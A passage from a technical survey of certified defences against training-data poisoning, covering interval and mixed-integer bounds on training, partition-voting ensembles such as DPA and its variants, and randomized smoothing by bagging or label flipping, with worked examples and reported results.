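*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) proves that the same growth affects every model trained with interval arithmetic. FullCert propagates intervals through training much as AGT does, but for an attacker who may shift every feature of every training example by up to $\epsilon$ and also make small changes to the test input. After each update, the half-width of a weight's interval equals its old half-width plus the learning rate times the half-width of the gradient's interval, so the weight's interval can never shrink.

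Lorenz and colleagues also ask when interval training converges. They assume bounded gradients, a decreasing learning rate, and a loss with a single optimum $\theta^*$ and no other flat points. Under these assumptions, ordinary gradient descent converges because $(\theta - \theta^*)$ times the gradient is positive away from $\theta^*$, so a step against the gradient moves towards the optimum. Interval bounds can't guarantee that this product is positive once the parameter interval contains the optimum. In the one-weight model without poison, the product is $2(\theta - \theta^*)^2$, which is never negative. But if $\theta - \theta^*$ is in $[-1, 1]$, interval multiplication gives $[-1,1] \times [-2,2] = [-2,2]$, which allows steps away from the optimum.

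They conclude that training should take few steps and that a small learning rate helps. The one-weight example supports taking few steps but complicates the advice on learning rate. Halving the rate to 0.125 slows the widening per step, but training then needs five steps to bring the clean weight to 0.76. By then the interval is 0.51 wide, compared with 0.31 after two steps at the original rate.

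FullCert's experiments used very small perturbations. On Two-Moons, a toy dataset of two crescents, training from scratch gave a certified accuracy of 75% at $\epsilon = 0.001$. On distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, which guessing would get right about half the time, it gave 60% at $\epsilon = 0.0001$. Models first trained on 100 trusted examples did better, and the closer they started to their final accuracy, the more predictions FullCert could certify. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. Ordinary floating-point software rounds its results, which could in principle push a true value just outside its bounds, though Lorenz and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible.

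### Other sources of looseness

AGT also loses precision by choosing the worst poisoned examples separately for each weight. Suppose poisoning one example can raise only the first weight, by 1, and poisoning another can raise only the second, also by 1. An attacker who can poison only one example can raise the sum of the two weights by at most 1, but AGT's box allows an increase of 2.

Depth also loosens the bounds. If a neuron has 50 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.1 and an interval of width 1, its pre-activation interval has width 5. Another such layer can multiply the width by five. Plain intervals are computed as if all the inputs could reach their worst values together. The backward pass then multiplies these wide intervals again to compute gradients. Sosnin and colleagues note that both interval and CROWN bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

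Cross-entropy loss makes the bounds especially loose when there are many classes. Suppose a classifier has ten outputs, each known only to lie between $-1$ and $1$. The probability of one class is highest when its output is $1$ and the other nine are $-1$, which gives 0.45. Interval arithmetic gives every class this upper bound, so the ten bounds add up to 4.5, although the probabilities must add up to 1. The gradient intervals are computed from these bounds, so they are also too wide. Sosnin and colleagues therefore get weaker guarantees for problems with many classes than for regression or two-class problems. For handwritten digits, they first compressed each image to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The compression doesn't weaken the guarantee in that experiment, because the attacker could change only the labels.

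### What the household-electricity experiment found

Sosnin and colleagues used a dataset of about two million household electricity records to measure how network size and training settings affect the bounds. Their standard network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons and trained for one epoch, with batches of 10,000 and a learning rate of 0.02. The attacker could change the features of 100 examples per batch by up to 0.01. After each step, the researchers computed bounds on the network's mean squared error on test data.

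Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds. Larger batches had tighter ones, because the same 100 poisoned examples made up a smaller share of each average. They were 1% of a batch of 10,000 and all of a batch of 100, the smallest size tested. A higher learning rate made the network learn faster, but it also made the bounds loosen faster. With the standard settings, the error bounds remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in every batch.

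The one-weight example shows why larger batches have limited benefit. With $b$ copies of the example instead of four, the interval's width after $t$ steps is $(1.5^t - 1)/b$. The width is inversely proportional to the batch size but grows exponentially with the number of steps. Doubling the batch halves the width, but adding two steps then more than doubles it again.

Useful bounds therefore often need larger batches and fewer epochs than usual. In the digit experiment, Sosnin and colleagues put all 60,000 training images in a single batch and trained for three epochs, so training consisted of three updates to a linear classifier. For retinal scans and steering angles, they first trained the network on data they assumed to be clean, then used AGT to fine-tune only the last layer or layers for two epochs.

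It is hard to tell how loose the bounds are on realistic data, because nobody can compute the true range. Sosnin and colleagues attacked the electricity model, altering the features of 2,000 examples per batch to push chosen weights as far as possible. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean one, while AGT's boxes extended well beyond them. Part of that gap may come from weak attacks, since the researchers chose the changes with a simple heuristic.

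### Solving each training step exactly

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) replaces interval arithmetic within each training step with an exact optimization problem. The weights are variables, and the constraints encode the attacker's possible changes, the forward pass, the loss, the backward pass and the update. A solver finds the smallest and largest value each weight can take after the step, so a model with $m$ weights needs $2m$ such problems per step. The solutions form the box from which the next step starts.

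One of their examples shows how this tightens the bounds in the forward pass alone. Two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 2. One hidden neuron computes their sum and another computes $x_1 - x_2$, with negative values set to zero. The output is the second neuron minus the first. The hidden neurons lie in $[0,4]$ and $[0,2]$, so interval arithmetic gives an output range of $[-4, 2]$. The solver finds the true range, $[-4, 0]$, because the difference of two non-negative numbers can't exceed their sum.

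The problem also includes the old weight in both places where it appears in the update, so the bounds can shrink. In the one-weight example, this method would follow the true recurrence, $0.5w + 0.125$, and settle at 0.25.

Lorenz and colleagues compared certified accuracy on Two-Moons for an attacker who can shift the features of the training data.

| Method | $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | $\epsilon = 0.001$ | $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
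|---|---|---|---|
| AGT | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| FullCert | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

For small changes, extra precision doesn't help, because intervals already certify almost every correct prediction. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the exact steps recover most of what the interval methods lose. FullCert's result there varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. On a breast cancer dataset at $\epsilon = 0.01$, MIBP-Cert reached 51% and FullCert 38%.

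The method accepts any threat model that can be written with the solver's constraints. Lorenz and colleagues used this to study missing answers in a health survey of 714 people over 50. They proved that 95.8% of the model's test predictions would stay the same whichever valid values filled the gaps in the training data. The model was right only 56% of the time, so its predictions were stable but often wrong.

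Solving the problems exactly takes a lot of computation because each one involves yes-or-no choices, such as whether a neuron is on for a given example. In the worst case, the search grows exponentially with the number of neurons times the batch size. Over the first two steps of training, the solver explored four branches with a batch size of 10 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, but 174,552 with a batch size of 100 and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

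### Solving the whole of training at once

MIBP-Cert still reduces its bounds to a box after every training step, which discards any relation between the weights. Sosnin and colleagues avoid this by writing the entire training run as one mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* also uses this kind of program.

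For every training example $i$, a variable $s_i$ equals 1 if the attacker tampers with it and 0 otherwise, and the constraint $\sum_i s_i \le n$ enforces the budget. The same $s_i$ applies at every step and to every weight, so the attacker can no longer choose different examples for different weights. For a ReLU with input $\hat z$ and output $z$, another 0-or-1 variable $a$ records whether the neuron is on:

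$$z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad z \le \hat z + M(1 - a), \qquad z \le M a,$$

where $M$ is a number larger than any value the neuron can reach. If $a = 1$, these constraints force $z = \hat z$, and if $a = 0$, they force $z = 0$. The variable $a$ also serves as the neuron's slope in the backward pass. The program contains a copy of the weights for each step, and the update rule links each copy to the next. A solver minimizes and maximizes each final weight in turn.

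Two features make this program hard to solve, namely the whole-number variables and the products of variables, such as weights times activations. Sosnin and colleagues test relaxations that remove one or both. The first lets each 0-or-1 variable take any value in between, which means that the attacker can spread one label flip over many examples, flipping each of them partly. The second replaces a product $c = ab$ with linear inequalities. If $a$ and $b$ both lie in $[0,1]$, these are

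$$c \ge 0, \qquad c \ge a + b - 1, \qquad c \le a, \qquad c \le b.$$

At $a = b = 0.5$ they allow any $c$ from 0 to 0.5, but the true product is 0.25. Both relaxations keep the bounds sound because they only add possibilities.

The comparison used a similar half-moons dataset with 128 examples and a linear classifier with ten weights. The attacker could flip one label. Training took 14 steps, with batches of 64. The table gives the total width of the ten final intervals, with computing time in brackets. The solver treated the steps either one at a time, with a box after each, or all together.

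| Method | One step at a time | All 14 steps together |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 (2.2 s) | – |
| Both relaxations | 311.3 (66 s) | 207.7 (157 s) |
| Whole numbers relaxed | 296.4 (4,418 s) | 201.9 (33,157 s) |
| Products relaxed | 207.5 (355 s) | 16.6 (9,020 s) |
| Exact program | 198.5 (290 s) | 15.3 (3,240 s) |

Solving the whole run exactly gave bounds 22 times tighter than interval arithmetic but took nearly 1,500 times as long. Solving each step exactly, as MIBP-Cert does, removed only about two-fifths of the width. Most of the remaining looseness therefore arose between steps, where the box discards the relations between weights and the attacker can switch to a different label. Relaxing the whole-number variables raised the full-run width from 15.3 to 201.9, while relaxing the products raised it only to 16.6.

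Solving several steps at a time took far longer than solving the full program. Windows of five steps took about 15 hours and gave a width of 52.2, while windows of seven took longer still and gave a looser width of 65.1. The looser result is probably due to the limit of one hour per problem, since a solver that runs out of time has to return the best bound it has proved so far. The full program also has the advantage of starting from known weights, whereas every window after the first starts from a box.

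With a single flipped label, the researchers could check the bounds by training a model for each of the 128 possible flips. For each weight, some flip reached the lower bound and some flip reached the upper one, so the individual intervals were exact. The box still certified slightly fewer predictions than were actually safe, because no single flip pushes every weight to its worst value at once. Bounding combinations of weights as well as individual ones would narrow this gap but would require solving more problems.

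For this small task, the 128 training runs would be a simpler certificate than the program, though covering every set of five flips would take about 265 million runs. The program also grows quickly, because it needs a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron, for each example in each batch, at every step. The standard electricity network would need about 100 million variables for its single epoch. The formulation also can't represent cross-entropy exactly, so the experiment used the hinge loss, which is made of straight-line pieces.

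### Replacing the network with a kernel machine

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, avoid following the weights through training. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by how their outputs respond to small changes in the weights:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x', \theta_0),$$

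where $\theta_0$ are the starting weights. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that this kernel stays almost constant. In the limit of infinite width and under suitable training conditions, the trained network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with this kernel. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin.

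The solution of a support vector machine satisfies a fixed set of equations and inequalities, so a certificate can bound every solution that poisoned data could produce without tracking hundreds of training updates. This keeps errors from building up from step to step.

The kernel certificates rely on a stronger assumption about the model. Sosnin and colleagues, who developed AGT at the same time, point out that these certificates are deterministic only for infinitely wide networks and cover fewer kinds of attack than AGT. AGT, FullCert and MIBP-Cert bound the weights of the finite network that the developer trains, provided its starting weights, data order and training settings are fixed.

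## How does voting over separate partitions of the data yield a certificate?

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) confines each poisoned example to one member of an ensemble, so it does not need to follow a network's weights through training. Levine and Feizi's proof relies only on vote counts, so it works for any deterministic learning algorithm, including deep networks of any design. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes voting over partitions or random samples as the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning.

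### Hash, train and vote

The developer first chooses the number of partitions, $k$, and a hash function $h$, a fixed rule that turns each training example $t$ into a whole number. Example $t$ goes to the partition given by the remainder when $h(t)$ is divided by $k$. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as $h(t)$. With 50 partitions, an image whose pixel values add up to 103,212 goes to partition 12.

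The developer then trains a base model $f_i$ on each partition $i$. To classify an input $x$, the ensemble counts the number $n_c$ of base models that predict each class $c$ and returns the class with the most votes. A tie goes to the class with the lower index.

### The certified radius

Suppose the ensemble predicts class $c$ for input $x$. Levine and Feizi prove that this prediction stays the same if the attacker inserts or deletes at most

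$$\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

examples. The brackets $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ mean rounding down. The term $\mathbf{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$, and 0 otherwise. The number $\rho(x)$ is the certified radius of the prediction.

Each inserted or deleted example changes exactly one partition, so an attacker who makes a total of $n$ insertions and deletions can alter at most $n$ partitions. The base models for the other partitions train on the same data as before and cast the same votes, so at most $n$ votes change. Each changed vote reduces the lead of the winning class $c$ over a given rival $c'$ by at most two, because $c$ can lose one vote and $c'$ can gain one. After the attack, the lead is therefore at least $n_c - n_{c'} - 2n$. Class $c$ still wins if this bound is at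 least $\mathbf{1}[c' < c]$ for every rival $c'$, which is true whenever $n \le \rho(x)$.

Suppose 50 base models cast 31, 15 and 4 votes for three classes, so the margin between the top two is 16. If the winner also wins ties, the radius is 8, since eight changed votes would leave the top two classes level at 23. If the winner loses ties, the radius is $\lfloor 15/2 \rfloor = 7$. Seven changed votes would leave it ahead by 24 to 22, but an eighth would create a tie, which it loses. The third class doesn't affect the radius, because lifting it above the winner would take 14 changes.

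An attack with nine insertions can succeed even if ties go to the original winner. Suppose each base model copies the label of the most similar image in its partition. The attacker adds nine near-copies of the test image, labeled as the runner-up class. Brightening one pixel of a copy by one step adds 1 to its pixel sum, which moves the copy to the next partition. The attacker can therefore place one copy in each of nine partitions whose models vote for the winner. Unless a partition already contains a closer match, its model copies the attacker's label. If all nine models switch, the vote becomes 22 to 24 and the prediction changes.

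### Keeping the other votes fixed

The proof requires every model with an unaltered partition to cast the same vote as before, which is why the hash may depend only on the example. If the developer instead assigned examples in file order, the first to partition 0, the second to partition 1, and so on, an attacker who inserted one example at the top of the file would push every other example into the next partition, and all 50 models could change. With the pixel sum, the other examples stay in their partitions.

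Each base model must also depend only on the contents of its partition. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each partition by pixel values before training, so that its examples always appear in the same order. They also fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates random choices such as starting weights and image crops, using each partition's number as its seed. A shared seed would give an equally valid certificate, but the models would tend to make the same mistakes. In one handwritten-digit test with 3,000 partitions, separate seeds raised the ensemble's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.9%, even though the average base model became slightly less accurate.

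Statistics shared between partitions can also break the guarantee. Levine and Feizi adapted existing training code that rescaled images using constants computed from the whole training set, so one inserted image could have slightly changed the input to every base model. They computed the constants separately for each partition instead.

### When the attacker can change only part of the data

If the attacker can only flip labels, the base models can safely share the images. In Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version of DPA, every base model learns from all the images but only from the labels in its own partition. Levine and Feizi first train one network on the images without their labels, for example to predict how far an image has been rotated, and use it to extract features. Each base model then learns to classify these features from its own labels. Sharing the network doesn't weaken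 the proof, because it is trained without labels and flipping them can't change it. The proof would fail if the attacker could insert images, since one new image could alter the features that all the models rely on.

Trusted images also allow a more even division of the data. Levine and Feizi sort all the images and assign them to partitions in turn, so the partitions are almost equal in size. Label flips don't affect the order, so each image stays in its partition when its label changes. The formula for the radius is the same, but each label flip counts as one change instead of two. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, half the test images remain correct and certified at 392 label flips, compared with nine insertions or deletions in the general version.

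*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to data whose parts depend on one another. The method divides the dataset into a trusted part and a part that the attacker may change. The rule that assigns an item to a partition may use the item itself and all the trusted data, but no other untrusted item. One poisoned item therefore still affects only one partition, so the same proof holds.

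Gosch and colleagues apply this to graphs, such as networks of scientific papers linked by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. They trust the features and partition the labels, the links or both. Plain partitioning works badly here because the data are sparse. On the citation network Cora-ML, which has seven classes, 281 partitions leave an average of four labelled nodes in each. Even with 80 partitions, the ensemble's clean accuracy is close to 40%, compared with about 79% for one model trained on all the data. Dividing the links among more than 50 partitions leaves almost no connections in each. A model that ignores links is immune to attacks on them, so a certificate against such attacks is useful only if its certified accuracy is higher than that model's accuracy.

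Gosch and colleagues address this by generating extra training data within each partition. They spread the partition's few labels along links to neighbouring nodes, train a model, and add its most confident predictions as further labels. To replace missing links, they connect nodes that the model places in the same class. Each partition uses only its own untrusted data, so a poisoned label or link still affects only one vote. The ensemble's clean accuracy typically returns to between 70% and 80%, and its certified accuracy also rises. However, the method relies on linked nodes usually belonging to the same class, and generating links takes a lot of computation on large graphs.

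### Using each example in several models

DPA's certificate assumes that every poisoned example takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, reduce this worst-case damage by training several models on each example. They split the data into $kd$ parts instead of $k$ and train $kd$ models, each on $d$ parts, or about $1/k$ of the data. Each part is used to train $d$ models, so a single example influences $d$ of the $kd$ models, the same share as in DPA.

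The benefit comes from disagreement among the $d$ models that share a part. For a rival class $c'$, the largest reduction in the winner's lead that an attacker can achieve by poisoning part $j$ is

$$s_j = \sum_{i \text{ trained on } j} \left(1 + \mathbf{1}[f_i(x) = c] - \mathbf{1}[f_i(x) = c']\right).$$

A model that votes for the winner contributes 2 to this sum. One that already votes for the rival contributes 0, since the attacker gains nothing by changing its vote, and one that votes for any other class contributes 1. The prediction is safe against $n$ insertions or deletions if, for every rival, the $n$ largest values of $s_j$ add up to at most $n_c - n_{c'} - \mathbf{1}[c' < c]$.

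Wang and colleagues illustrate this with six DPA models that vote three for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One poisoned example can turn a cat vote into a dog vote and create a tie at two each. With $d = 2$ there are 12 models, and the same proportions give six votes for cat and two for each other animal. If no two models that vote for cat share a part, one poisoned example can remove at most one cat vote while adding two dog votes, so cat still wins by five to four. If two of them do share a part, poisoning that part could turn both into dog votes and create a tie at four each.

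For the same set of votes, this certificate is never smaller than the one from DPA's rule. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, it increased the radius for 38% of test images, usually by one. Clean accuracy stayed about the same because each model trains on as much data as before. However, the method requires training $d$ times as many models. As $d$ grows, it approaches a vote over all possible random samples of the data, which would take infinitely many models.

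### Holding a second round

A base model scores every class and votes for the one with the highest score. DPA ignores the other scores, so in the 31–15–4 example it doesn't consider which of the top two classes scores higher in the four models that voted for the third. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses this information in a second round. The first round selects the two classes with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

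In this example, classes A, B and C get 31, 15 and 4 votes, and ties go to the earlier letter. If all four models that voted for C score A above B, A wins the second round by 35 to 15. An attacker then has to change 11 votes to make B win, instead of nine with a single round.

The certificate must also cover attacks on the first round. An attacker could eliminate A by giving both B and C more votes than A. This takes 15 changes, for example moving two votes from A to B and 13 from A to C, which leaves A with 16 votes and B and C with 17 each. Alternatively, the attacker could get C past B in the first round and have it beat A in the second. Passing B takes six changes, and beating A takes 22 if all 15 models that vote for B score A above C. The smallest attack overall needs 11 changes, so the prediction is safe against ten, compared with eight under DPA.

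A run-off doesn't help for every input. Suppose all 15 B models score C above A. A would then lead C by only 31 to 19 in a second round. C needs six changes to pass B and reach that round, and seven to beat A in it. The certificate counts these requirements separately and uses the larger number, so it guarantees safety against only six changes, fewer than DPA does. An attacker would in fact need ten changes to meet both requirements.

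On average the run-off certifies more, especially at large budgets, where Finite Aggregation's advantage over DPA shrinks and can become negative. The table gives the largest gains in certified accuracy over DPA, in percentage points, reported for each method on three image datasets.

| Change to DPA | Models to train | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Aggregation, $d = 32$ | 32 times as many | 3.05 | 3.87 | 4.77 |
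| Run-Off Election | The same number | 4.73 | 3.14 | 3.18 |

The run-off needs no extra training because it uses scores the models already produce. With 250 partitions of CIFAR-10, Rezaei and colleagues trained the run-off's models in about three hours on one graphics processor, while Finite Aggregation with $d = 16$ took 47 hours. The run-off can slightly reduce certified accuracy at small budgets. It also slightly reduces clean accuracy, because models that got an input wrong in the first round still influence the second.

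Adding a run-off to Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to another 4.79 points. Rezaei and colleagues also tested a "boosted" DPA that trains several models with different seeds on each partition and averages their scores into a single vote, so a poisoned example still affects only one vote.

Boosted DPA with a run-off certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at a budget of 20, compared with 19.9% for Finite Aggregation with the same number of models. Most of this gain comes from the averaging, because the run-off never added more than 3.7 points to boosted DPA. The 47.6% result also looks like an outlier. It used 32 models per partition, and with 16 the figure was only 27.5%, whereas doubling the number of models in the other settings compared changed the results by less than one point.

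### Certifying many predictions at once

DPA's certified accuracy is calculated as if the attacker could prepare a separate poisoned dataset for each test input. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates how many predictions a single poisoned dataset can change.

For example, suppose six base models vote on two test inputs. On the first input, models 1 and 2 vote for the correct class, and the other four each vote for a different wrong class. On the second, only models 3 and 4 are correct, and the other four again vote for different wrong classes. The correct class wins ties. One poisoned example can change the first prediction only by changing the vote of model 1 or 2, and the second only by changing the vote of model 3 or 4, so neither prediction has a certificate of its own. But no single example can change both predictions,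 so at least one must stay correct.

To find the worst case for a whole test set, Chen and colleagues write the attack as an integer program. For each base model $g$, a variable $A_g$ equals 1 if the attacker alters its training data. For DPA, at most $n$ of these variables may equal 1. They assume that the attacker can choose every vote of an altered model, and they maximize the number of predictions that change. The collective certificate is the number of predictions that remain unchanged in this worst case.

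To save computation, Chen and colleagues also split the test set into small groups, find the worst attack on each group and add up the damage. This is sound because it lets the attacker vary the attack between groups more freely than a real attacker could. With one input per group, the result is the same as that of DPA's individual certificates. On image data, where the solver ran out of time on the full program, grouping gave better bounds.

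For CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions and a budget of ten insertions or deletions, individual certificates guarantee that 47.1% of predictions stay correct, and the collective certificate guarantees 51.1%. Both use the same models, so the four-point gain comes entirely from the calculation. With only one change allowed, Wang and colleagues found gaps of less than one point between the two kinds of certificate. Like an average error rate, the collective guarantee doesn't identify which predictions will stay correct. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* applies the same kind of calculation to the individual tokens a language model predicts.

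Chen and colleagues also propose hash bagging, which allows more freedom in choosing the number of models and the size of their training sets. Bagging, an older ensemble method, trains each model on a random sample of the data. One example may appear in many samples, and an attacker can look for the examples that reach the most models. Hash bagging divides the data several times, each time with a different hash function, so each example appears in at most one training set per division. For instance, 40 models that each train on 5% of the data require two divisions, so one insertion can affect at most two of the 40 votes.

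With 50 models on CIFAR-10 and a budget of five, ordinary bagging certified nothing, while hash bagging certified 58.6% of predictions individually. The training sets in that test didn't overlap, which makes hash bagging the same as DPA. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of models and the size of their training sets, the collective certificate was largest when the sets covered all the data without overlapping. Hash bagging is more flexible than DPA because it allows overlap, but overlap did not make the certificates stronger in these tests.

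### What the vote count leaves out

The DPA proof assumes that changing one example can switch a base model's vote to any class the attacker wants. This is true of the models that copy the label of the most similar image, but it is often too pessimistic for other models. With 50 partitions of CIFAR-10, each model trains on about 1,000 images, and replacing one of them may not change the model's vote on a given input, but DPA still counts that vote as lost. The later variants keep this assumption and certify more by limiting how much a changed vote can affect the result.

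Levine and Feizi give an example in which the assumption does not weaken the certificate. To distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, they first group the 13,007 unlabelled training images into two clusters and then give each base model a single label. The model predicts that label for test images in the same cluster as the labelled image, and the other digit for the rest. Flipping the label therefore always reverses the model's vote, as the proof assumes. The ensemble classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and all of those predictions were certified against 5,952 label flips, almost 46% of the training labels.

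*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* replaces the assumption that a single label flip can change a base model's vote with the number of flips each base model can withstand. This gives larger certificates when there are few, large partitions. The advantage shrinks as the partitions become smaller and more numerous, and it disappears once a single flip can change a base model's vote.

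## What does randomized smoothing over the training set certify?

Randomized smoothing over training sets limits how likely a poisoned example is to affect a base model, whereas partition voting confines the example to one base model. Each base model trains on its own random version of the data, which the developer makes by sampling examples, flipping labels or adding noise to inputs. For a test input $x$, let $p_c(D)$ be the probability that a base model trained on a random version of $D$ predicts class $c$. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest $p_c(D)$.

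Suppose an attacker turns $D$ into $D'$. If the two datasets often lead to the same random training set, a base model usually can't reflect the difference between them. The total variation distance $\delta$ measures this overlap. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two randomizations give to any one event. "The base model predicts class $c$" is such an event, so

$$|p_c(D') - p_c(D)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every class } c.$$

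The leading class's probability therefore falls by at most $\delta$, and the runner-up's rises by at most $\delta$. If the two probabilities differ by more than $2\delta$, the prediction can't change. The argument doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so it covers deep networks and even randomized training procedures.

### Training on random samples

In bagging, each base model trains on $m$ examples drawn at random from the $N$ in the dataset, with replacement, so the same example can come up twice. Suppose the attacker has replaced $r$ examples. One draw misses all of them with probability $1 - r/N$, and all $m$ draws miss them with probability $(1 - r/N)^m$. Now imagine drawing the same positions from the clean and the poisoned dataset. Whenever the draws miss the replaced positions, the two samples are identical and so are the probabilities of each prediction. The outcomes can differ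 only in the remaining cases, so

$$\delta = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)^m.$$

For $N = 60{,}000$, $m = 100$ and $r = 100$, $\delta$ is about 0.154, so the probabilities of the two leading classes must differ by more than about 0.31 for a prediction to be certified. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 meet this condition, but 0.6 and 0.4 do not.

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) reaches the same condition for replacements through a longer derivation, and proves that no better condition is possible without assumptions about the learning algorithm. In the worst case, every sample that contains a replaced position switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up. The paper's analysis certifies more when the attacker can only delete or only insert examples.

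| What the attacker does to $r$ examples | The gap must exceed | With the numbers above |
|---|---|---|
| Replace them | $2\left[1 - (1 - r/N)^m\right]$ | 0.307 |
| Insert them | $(1 + r/N)^m - 1$ | 0.181 |
| Delete them | $1 - (1 - r/N)^m$ | 0.154 |

Deletion does the least harm because no sample contains poisoned examples. The leading class can lose support from samples that included the deleted examples, but the runner-up gains none from poisoned samples.

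Small samples are less likely to contain poison, but they also produce less accurate base models. Once $\delta$ reaches one half, the gap would have to exceed 1, so bagging can't certify any prediction. $\delta$ reaches one half when $r$ is about $0.69\,N/m$. With samples of 100 from the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, the limit is 414 replacements, and with samples of 500 from the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, it is 69. On MNIST, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of test images as correct against 100 arbitrary changes, using samples of 100. On CIFAR-10, they certified considerably more images when the base models started from a pretrained network than when they didn't. They assumed that the images used for pretraining were free of poison.

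### What a finite number of models can prove

There are $N^m$ possible samples, so nobody can compute $p_c$ exactly for a neural network. Developers instead train $b$ base models and use their vote counts to infer bounds on the probabilities. Jia and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, whose lower bound exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most $\alpha$. If all $b$ models agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/b}$. The table applies this method to one test input with two possible classes, for $\alpha = 0.001$ and samples of 100 from 60,000 examples.

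| Base models, all in agreement | Lower bound on the leading probability | Replacements certified |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 339 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 406 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 413 |
| No limit | 1 | 414 |

Ten models are too few to certify anything, even when they are unanimous. With 1,000 models, the certified budget shrinks only a little when the vote is unanimous, but more when it is close. If 650 of 1,000 models choose the leading class, the lower bound on its probability is only about 0.60, which cuts the certified budget from 97 replacements to about 64. The procedure of Jia and colleagues abstains when the lower bound for the leading class doesn't exceed the upper bound for the runner-up.

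Reusing the same models for many test inputs requires higher confidence in each certificate. To keep the chance of even one wrong certificate below 0.1%, Jia and colleagues divide $\alpha$ by the number of test inputs. For 10,000 test images and ten classes, each bound may then fail with probability at most $10^{-8}$. At that level, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models gives a lower bound of 0.982 and certifies 393 replacements, or 0.66% of the training set. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni report the same limit in *BagFlip* (2022), where bagging's certified accuracy on MNIST drops to zero beyond 0.66%. They also point out that the developer has to train new models after a fixed number of predictions, once the allowance for error is used up. Deterministic certificates, such as those of AGT and DPA, need no allowance for error, so they hold for any number of predictions.

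The probabilistic certificate describes the ideal vote over all possible samples, which the trained models only estimate. It also requires the attacker to fix the poisoned data before the developer draws the samples. Chen and colleagues certify bagging against a stronger attacker who knows which samples are drawn, so their budgets for ordinary bagging are much smaller.

### Flipping labels at random

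Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, keep the whole training set and flip each label with probability $q$. If an attacker has changed $r$ labels, the random versions of the clean and the poisoned labels still overlap, since chance flips can undo or imitate the attacker's changes. For two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the leading one. The prediction holds if

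$$r \le \frac{\ln \dfrac{1}{4p(1-p)}}{2(1-2q)\ln\dfrac{1-q}{q}}.$$

More noise lowers the denominator, but it makes the base models' predictions less certain, which lowers $p$. A slower calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same $p$.

The formula needs $p$ to be extremely close to 1, and sampling can't establish that. With $q = 0.3$ and 1,000 unanimous models, the lower bound of 0.993 certifies only five flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier trained by least squares. Its score for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels,

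$$\text{score} = \sum_i a_i y_i,$$

where each $y_i$ is 0 or 1 and the classifier answers 1 if the score is at least one half. The weights $a_i$ depend on the training inputs and the test input, but not on the labels. The developer computes them once, and the effect of any set of flips follows by addition, without retraining.

Rosenfeld and colleagues use the Chernoff bound to limit the probability that a sum of independent random terms falls on the wrong side of one half. For any $t > 0$, the quantity $e^{t(1/2 - \text{score})}$ is at least 1 whenever the score is at most one half, so its average is at least the probability of that event. Because the flips are independent, this average is a product with one factor per label. The algorithm picks the $t$ that gives the smallest bound. The resulting bound on $p$ is not its exact value, but it holds with certainty and takes about as long to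 compute as an ordinary prediction.

The method relies on features that the poisoned labels could not have influenced. For Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, Rosenfeld and colleagues took features from a network trained on ImageNet images that included neither animal. With $q = 0.0001$, they certified that 81.3% of test images would be classified correctly despite 23 flipped labels. The same number of flips could change more than 99% of an undefended network's predictions. At this noise level, most random versions of the labels contain no flips. Under the formula, certifying a prediction against 23 flips requires showing that the opposite answer has a probability below about $10^{-184}$, which is too small to establish by sampling models.

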